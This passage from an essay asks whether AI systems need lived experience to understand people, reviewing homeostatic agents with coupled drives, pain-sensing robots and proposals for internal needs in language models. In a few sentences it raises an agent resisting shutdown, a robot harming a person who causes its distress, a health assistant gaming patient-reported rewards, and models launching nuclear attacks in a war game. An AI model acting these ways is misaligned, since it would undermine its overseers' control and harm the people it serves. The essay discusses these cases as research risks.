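### An experiment to separate the causes

The legal question is easier to test because students and judges are both available. Researchers could write appeals that each include a sympathetic fact, which matters legally in only some of them. For instance, a threat to the defendant's family might show that he acted under duress, while his kindness to animals would not. A separate panel of senior judges would agree beforehand which facts should count. To score well, participants would have to tell the two kinds of fact apart rather than always ignore sympathetic facts or always be swayed by them.

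All participants would get the same papers and instructions:

| Participants | Length of life | Practice in judging |
|---|---|---|
| Law students in their twenties | Short | None |
| Law students in their sixties | Long | None |
| Judges in their sixties, newly appointed | Long | Little |
| Judges in their sixties with twenty years on the bench | Long | Much |
| A model with further training on published opinions | None | None |
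| The same model, trained instead by deciding past cases and learning what followed | None | Simulated |

Information about what followed each decision would include whether a higher court overturned it, whether the defendant offended again and, if judges agreed to share it, what they had said in private. If practice matters more than a long life, the older students should do no better than the younger ones, and the model that learned from its decisions should approach the experienced judges. If a long life matters more, the older students should do nearly as well as the judges, and the extra training should help the model much less. The researchers could repeat the test with instructions that explained when sympathy may count. If the models then caught up at once, the original instructions were probably the problem.

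For war, people, including some who have seen combat, would have to play Payne's game under the same rules as the models. Half the games should continue after the deadline, so that players have to govern what is left of their countries. If veterans, civilians and models all used nuclear weapons freely in the original version but rarely in the longer one, the form of the game would explain Payne's result. The models' lack of experience would be a better explanation if people made concessions in both versions and models never did, even after training on accounts of compromise.

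Researchers could also score how well each player predicts its opponent's moves. Payne's models already made such predictions. On the last turn of one game, Gemini relied on GPT-5.2's long record of restraint and predicted an all-out conventional mobilisation, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear attack.

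## Experiments on artificial agents with bodies and needs

A homeostatic agent must keep an internal quantity, such as its energy, within bounds, or it stops working. In this limited sense it has something to lose, unlike the language models in Payne's war game, which lost nothing of their own when they were defeated. Researchers build such agents, and robots with something like a sense of pain, partly because they expect a machine with needs of its own to respond better to the needs of others. The agents are tiny compared with a language model and can't talk, so researchers can't ask them how an emigrant feels. But researchers can change one part of an agent without changing the rest, which they can't do with people.

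### Sharing food

Brown capuchin monkeys will share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it. Yoshida and Man built a simulation of this situation in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and extended it in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025).

Their agents learn by reinforcement. They try actions, receive a number called a reward after each one, and gradually come to favour the actions that bring more reward over time. Engineers usually attach the reward to some outside result, such as points in a game. Yoshida and Man attach it to the agent's drive, *D*, which measures how far its internal state is from a set point, the level at which it should be. The reward is

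*r*ₜ₊₁ = *β*(*D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁)

where *t* is the time step and *β* is a positive constant that sets the scale. The agent gains reward when its drive falls and loses reward when its drive rises, so eating pays when its energy is low.

They used three environments:

1. In the food-sharing environment, each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step. One agent, the possessor, can eat the food or pass it to its partner, who can do nothing. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.
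2. In the grid environment, the partner is stuck at one end of a row of five positions and the food is at the other. The possessor has to fetch the food, carry it across and hand it over. Energy is now a number that falls slightly at every step.
3. In the field environment, both agents move around in two dimensions and either can collect food. An agent whose energy falls too low can't move, and will starve unless the other brings it something. Accidents occasionally strand an agent in the same way.

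Some agents could observe their partner's energy. Some had a drive coupled to their partner's, so that the partner's need counted as partly their own:

*D* = *D*(possessor) + *w* × *D*(partner), with *w* = 0.5.

The table shows what the possessor learned to do in the food-sharing environment.

| Observes partner's energy | Drive coupled to partner's | What it did with the food |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Kept it |
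| Yes | No | Kept it |
| No | Yes | Passed it often, whether or not the partner needed it |
| Yes | Yes | Passed it more selectively, when the partner was low |

Agents in the other two environments also helped only if their drives were coupled. In the field, one coupled agent fetched a piece of food for a partner that could no longer move.

An example with invented energy levels shows why observation made no difference. Suppose that in the grid environment the set point is 0, the possessor's energy is −0.2 and the partner's is −0.6. The drive is the square of the energy level, so it is 0.04 for the possessor and 0.36 for the partner. A meal adds 0.1 to whoever eats it, and *β* is 100, as in the paper. Ignoring the small loss of energy at each step, the immediate rewards are:

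| Possessor | Reward for eating | Reward for passing the food |
|---|---|---|
| Only observes its partner | 100 × (0.04 − 0.01) = 3 | 100 × (0.04 − 0.04) = 0 |
| Has a coupled drive | 100 × (0.22 − 0.19) = 3 | 100 × (0.22 − 0.165) = 5.5 |

The observing agent observes that its partner is at −0.6, but its reward doesn't depend on that number. The coupled agent gets more reward by passing the food than by eating it. If the partner were at −0.3, the coupled agent would get only 2.5 for passing the food and more for eating it.

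The observing agent had more accurate information about its partner than any person has about another, so inaccurate information can't explain why it didn't help. It resembles the psychopathic patients who can recognise emotions without being moved by them. By contrast, the agent that was coupled to its partner but could not observe it fed the partner without any information about whether it was hungry.

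However, the result is less surprising than it sounds, because the coupled agent's reward is the reward for its own recovery plus half the reward for its partner's. An engineer could have written the same sum without considering empathy, by adding a bonus for feeding the partner. The experiment shows that these agents need a reason to help and that information alone doesn't give them one, but it doesn't show that the reason has to be shared distress.

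The field environment is a harder test, because helping might have benefited the helper there even without coupling. Both agents run on the same network, so if one learns to rescue, the other does too, and each benefits when it is the one stranded. Uncoupled agents still didn't learn to help, possibly because they discount reward by 1% per step. A reward 100 steps away counts for only about 37% of its value, and an accident strands a given agent only about once in 2,000 steps. An agent that discounted future reward less might have learned to help for its own benefit.

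### A smaller copy of the experiment

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the contrast in an agent that doesn't learn. The agent works out the likely results of each possible sequence of actions and picks the one with the best predicted internal state for itself. In a one-step version of the food-sharing task, it eats the food when the coupling strength is below about 0.91 and passes it when the strength is above that. With coupling, the possessor ends with 0.54 units of energy instead of 0.79, and the partner ends with 0.44 instead of 0.19.

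Sanyal also switched off the coupling, or fed it a false reading of the partner's energy, while leaving the rest of the agent intact. In both cases the agent stopped helping. In a longer task, where the agent had to carry food down a corridor, coupling led to a rescue only when living and moving used little energy. When they used more, the agent did not help at any strength of coupling that Sanyal tried.

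In an improvement on the original, the partner's death no longer ends the possessor's run, so the possessor can't gain time by keeping its partner alive. Sanyal also argues that the coupling is more than a bonus under another name, because the partner's distress changes the agent's internal state before any planning starts. But the score that the agent maximises still includes that distress. Nothing in the system is random, so the 64 repeated runs of each condition were identical and add no statistical weight. Sanyal claims only to have shown how this one controller works, and says that the result is not evidence of empathy or consciousness.

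### Reading a partner from outward signs

In the first experiments, the simulation simply handed the possessor its partner's energy level. People get no such reading of each other. For the 2025 extension, Yoshida and Man therefore hid the partner's energy and gave each agent an outward expression, rather like a face. It works like this:

1. A fixed function turns an agent's energy into five numbers that the other agent can see. Both agents have the same function.
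2. The possessor knows its own energy and its own expression. From these it trains a second network, the self-decoder, to work backwards from expression to energy.
3. It applies the self-decoder to its partner's expression, which gives an estimate of the partner's energy.
4. In the coupled versions, the need calculated from this estimate becomes part of the possessor's own drive.

In the grid environment, pairs survived for about 2,800 steps on average when the possessor had a coupled drive and could observe the estimate from a trained self-decoder. With an untrained decoder, they survived for about 1,200 steps. Agents that observed the estimate but had no coupling let their partners starve after about 340 steps, even with a trained decoder. The 1,200-step result was unexpected because the untrained decoder gave the agents a more or less arbitrary reading. Yoshida and Man say they need further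 experiments to understand why these coupled agents still kept their partners alive far longer than the uncoupled ones did.

The self-decoder is a simple working example of what simulation theorists think people do. The agent infers another's state by way of its own, using its own past states as training data. The artificial system's own experience therefore helps it describe another agent correctly, but the experiment gave it no other source to learn from. If the partner had reported its energy along with its expression a few thousand times, an agent with no energy level of its own could have learned the same conversion from expression to energy using those reports, which would amount to testimony.

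A stricter test of (b) would limit the possessor's experience. Researchers could train the self-decoder only on times when the possessor was slightly short of energy, then test it on a starving partner. If it misjudged the partner's state, and a decoder trained on the partner's reports did not, then the self-decoder would have needed data on starvation, but that data would not have had to come from the possessor's own experience.

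The method also depends on both agents expressing their states in the same way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent's expression includes a 0.8 when its energy is −0.6, but a partner of a different design shows 0.8 when it is well fed. The agent's self-decoder will interpret the partner's 0.8 as it would its own and return −0.6, so the agent will carry food across the grid to a partner that doesn't need any.

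A robot that read people this way would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its own signs of low power would help it recognise human hunger only if engineers had designed them to match human signs. The engineers would already need to know how hungry people look and sound, and they could give the robot that knowledge directly. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes a related distinction by reserving "interoception" for sensing one's own internal condition and introducing "allo-interoception" for modelling someone else's from outside evidence, which gives no direct access to what they feel.

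### Robots with pain sensors

Minoru Asada, in *Artificial Pain*, proposes a longer route from a robot's own experience to concern for others:

1. Engineers build a nervous system for pain into a robot.
2. The robot develops something like mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both to doing an action and to seeing another do it, and through these it may feel pain in others.
3. Emotional contagion, empathy and compassion develop from this.
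4. A simple form of morality emerges.

Such a robot would see someone hurt, recall a similar pain of its own and act to relieve the other person's. The plan resembles the everyday belief that people who have suffered understand suffering. The part Asada's group had built was a soft sensor, made of silicone rubber with a disc of iron particles above four small coils, which can tell the rub of a finger from the blow of a hammer. Asada calls the part about moral behaviour "the story of fantasy", and Yue (2022), in *The Making of Imago Hominis*, objects that Asada offers no empirical evidence for the first two steps either.

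Asada's team also connected touch sensors to Affetto, a robot that looks like a child's head and can turn the signals into facial expressions. In Science News' *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward ‘feeling’ pain*, Antonio Damasio compares this to a robot that smiles when someone talks to it. He says such a robot communicates something to people, but that this differs from computing an internal experience.

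Other engineers don't claim that their machines feel. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026) describes an industrial robot arm covered in pressure pads. A formula modelled on human reflexes converts the pressure on each pad into a "pain gain factor", which controls how the arm pulls away. The paper calls this artificial nociception, meaning the detection of potentially damaging contact, and distinguishes it from subjective pain.

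### An energy variable and a felt need

A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, but nobody thinks it feels bad. In *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, Lim and Yalçin (2026) ask what a robot would need in order to have such feelings. One suggestion is a central component modelled on the insula, a brain region that helps turn bodily states into feelings. It would label each state as good or bad for the robot, and the label would then inform everything else the robot does. They concede that a prewritten list of bad states and matching behaviours would presumably still not be enough, and suggest that the robot might have to learn its feelings from scratch by interacting with people who praise, forbid and comfort it.

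The same question applies to Yoshida and Man's agents. Their energy level is a number, and the equations would work just as well if it stood for the stock in a warehouse and the coupled agent were a manager whose bonus depended partly on another branch. The manager would send stock to that branch under the same conditions as the agent passes food, although a warehouse doesn't feel hunger. So nothing in the agent's behaviour shows that it feels a need. Those who think that feeling comes from self-regulation can reply that the number must do more, for instance by affecting the agent's ability to look after itself, as in the field environment, where a weak agent can no longer move. But a warehouse without stock may also be unable to pay for more, so they would have to add further conditions to exclude it.

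Man and Damasio were cautious about how close their self-regulating robots would come to feeling. Nerdist quotes them as concluding that such robots might benefit from "acting as if they have feeling" even if they never had full inner experience. Reporting an internal state is different from both having feelings and acting as if one has them. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) studies whether language models can track facts about their own workings, such as which of their component networks handle a given input. These facts were chosen partly because they are neither good nor bad for the model. A system could know such facts very well without having any needs.

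### Vulnerability as a route to care

In a 2023 article in *Science Robotics*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues warned that engineers were building machines with cognitive empathy but no affect, and that this promotes "sociopathic behaviors". They recommended making machines artificially vulnerable. USC Dornsife, the college where Damasio works, explains that human sociopaths at least fear consequences for themselves, whereas present AI systems have neither pain nor fear of death to restrain them. But human sociopaths are vulnerable and mortal, and they still feel little concern for others, so vulnerability alone can't be enough to produce that concern.

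Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to fill in what lies between vulnerability and concern:

1. An embodied agent is part of its world, so the world can damage its senses, limbs and capacity to decide.
2. Some of this damage is irreversible, and some of it ends the agent.
3. An agent that is to last must therefore keep many options open and learn how its world works.
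4. Other agents can widen or narrow those options, so over a long enough period it often pays to keep them in good condition.
5. An agent that models reliable partners as extensions of itself may come to treat their condition as its own.

They cite as support Yoshida and Man's results and an experiment in which an agent shared a space with a pet. The agent's only goal was to keep a wide variety of future states and actions possible. When those states included the pet's, the agent gave up some of its own freedom so that the pet could move around more.

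Neither experiment shows concern developing by the steps described. Yoshida and Man put the coupling in by hand, and the pet mattered because the designers had counted its states. If the argument is right, a patient enough agent would start helping without either of these design choices. Researchers could check this by rerunning the field environment with uncoupled agents that discount the future much less.

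Even if that worked, the fourth and fifth steps would lead the agent to favour partners who are useful and reliable. Christov-Moore and colleagues include caring for old people among the jobs they have in mind. A man with dementia does little to widen his carer's options and becomes less reliable over time. An agent that had learned to care in this way might therefore lose interest in him when he needed care most, whereas Franka went on caring for Klaas as he became able to do less for her.

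The proposal also has risks. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist being switched off, but they think powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. Lim and Yalçin add that a robot driven to reduce its own pain could try to remove its source. If the robot suffers when others suffer, that source might be a person seeking comfort from it.

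### Internal states for language models

Needs would matter more in a language model than in an agent on a grid, because people confide in language models. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) propose giving needs to models that process images and sound as well as text. They distinguish external embodiment, which is acting in the world, from internal embodiment, which is monitoring and regulating one's own internal state. Engineers have worked on external embodiment by connecting models to robots, but according to Kadambi and colleagues, nobody had yet applied internal embodiment, in its biological sense, to a multimodal language model. They suggest giving a model variables for energy, heat stress and arousal, which would change over time and alter what the model is rewarded for.

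Part of the researchers' evidence that models need internal embodiment comes from point-light displays, in which a dozen dots mark the joints of a human body. People recognise a person at once, but Google's Gemini 2.0 identified the dots as a constellation. Later models recognised the upright figure but failed when the researchers turned it by 20 degrees. This is weak support for that claim, because the later models improved without acquiring any needs.

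*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) argues more directly that language may carry less reliable information about the inside of the body than about the outside world. Several people can look at the same table and correct one another's descriptions, but nobody else can observe the sensations from a person's stomach or heart. That argument would fit Xu and colleagues' finding that models' ratings of words matched people's less well on bodily scales than on others. Giving a model an energy variable wouldn't necessarily supply what language leaves out, since the variable would describe the model's internal state and not a person's.

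Kadambi and colleagues also propose tests in which a model might have to "rest" or look for "food" when this conflicts with its task, or share resources with another agent whose state affects its own. A model that passed would show that it can regulate itself and help another agent. To find out whether internal variables also helped it understand people, researchers would need to compare two copies of the model, only one of which had them. They could ask both copies to predict, say, how particular people fasting for Ramadan would rate their mood and concentration at four in the afternoon, then compare the predictions with those people's own ratings.

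### Learning from the results of advice

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton use "experience" in a wider sense. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that systems trained on human data will struggle to get beyond what people already know, and that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years instead of single conversations. In one of their examples, a health assistant tracks a user's sleep and activity over a long period and adapts its advice. Its reward could come from measurements such as heart rate, or from the user's reports, such as how much a headache hurts.

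Such an assistant would have its own experience of advising people with headaches, but not of having a headache. It would be in the same position as Aristotle's doctor and Watanabe's physiotherapists, who learned about conditions by treating them. Its experience is therefore more relevant to (c) than to (a). An assistant that had advised thousands of elderly emigrants, and heard from them three years later, might know better than any one emigrant whether to look for a doctor or a flat first.

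But the assistant would have to wait three years for the answer, and by then many other things would have affected how each person was doing. The reports could also be misleading, because an assistant that is rewarded whenever users report less pain may learn to give replies that make them reluctant to complain.

### What a simulated life would have to contain

None of these agents has been through anything like old age, emigration or war. Christov-Moore and colleagues list ways to make a simulated agent's senses, strength, memory and energy depend on what happens to it. These would provide some of what is needed to simulate such lives. The table lists what else each life would need.

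| Simulated life | What present methods can supply | What is still hard to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Old age | Sensors that lose precision, motors that weaken, memories that fade, repairs that cost more energy | A long earlier life to compare with, friends who die, strangers who treat the agent as old |
| Emigration | A second world where learned habits and words no longer work, and no way back | People left behind who still matter, a reason for going, neighbours who behave as real ones would |
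| War | Danger, lasting injury, scarce supplies, comrades with coupled drives | Responsibility for killing, dread between attacks, a home to return to that has changed |

The order and pace of events would matter as much as which events occur. To experience ageing, an agent must first become good at tasks and then lose its abilities slowly enough to find other ways of doing them, so it must keep learning throughout. An agent whose sensors are blurred from the start has a disability instead. To experience emigration, an agent needs years in the first country before the move, or it will have no habits to unlearn and nobody to miss. Language models could play the neighbours and officials in the second country, but they would behave as text suggests such people behave, so the agent would be getting testimony in another form.

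Death is a particular problem for these experiments. Yoshida and Man's grid agents trained for a million steps, and the environment restarted whenever either agent's energy went out of bounds. They learned to avoid starvation by starving to death repeatedly, which no person can do. Christov-Moore and colleagues want simulations in which no outside reset revives an agent after it dies. But such an agent couldn't learn from its own death, so it would have to learn about death as people do, from narrow escapes and from losing others.

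The coupled drive doesn't handle the death of a partner. In the invented example above, the possessor's own drive was 0.04 and its total drive, including half its partner's, was 0.22. If the partner dies, the simulation continues and the partner's term drops out of the sum, the total falls to 0.04. The possessor then receives a reward of 100 × (0.22 − 0.04) = 18, more than three times what it would have earned by feeding its partner. If the designers instead fix the partner's term at its last value, the death has no effect on the possessor's reward, because only changes in drive produce reward. Yoshida and Man avoid the problem by ending the run when either agent fails. A simulation of war or old age couldn't do this, because living on after others have died is a large part of both experiences.

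If engineers solved all this, the agent would have had its own old age, in which its motors weakened and its memory lost entries. Researchers could then test whether that resembles human old age closely enough to help the agent understand it. They could ask the agent what particular people of 80 find hardest about their week, and compare its answers with those people's own and with those of a similar system that had only read about ageing.

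Lim and Yalçin point out that robots, unlike people, can build on one another's learning. Engineers could copy everything the aged agent had learned into a newly built machine. The copy would give the same answers as the original, and presumably the same advice, without having lived through any of that old age. If the original described old people well, the copy would too, so lived experience would be one way to acquire the ability but not necessary for having it.
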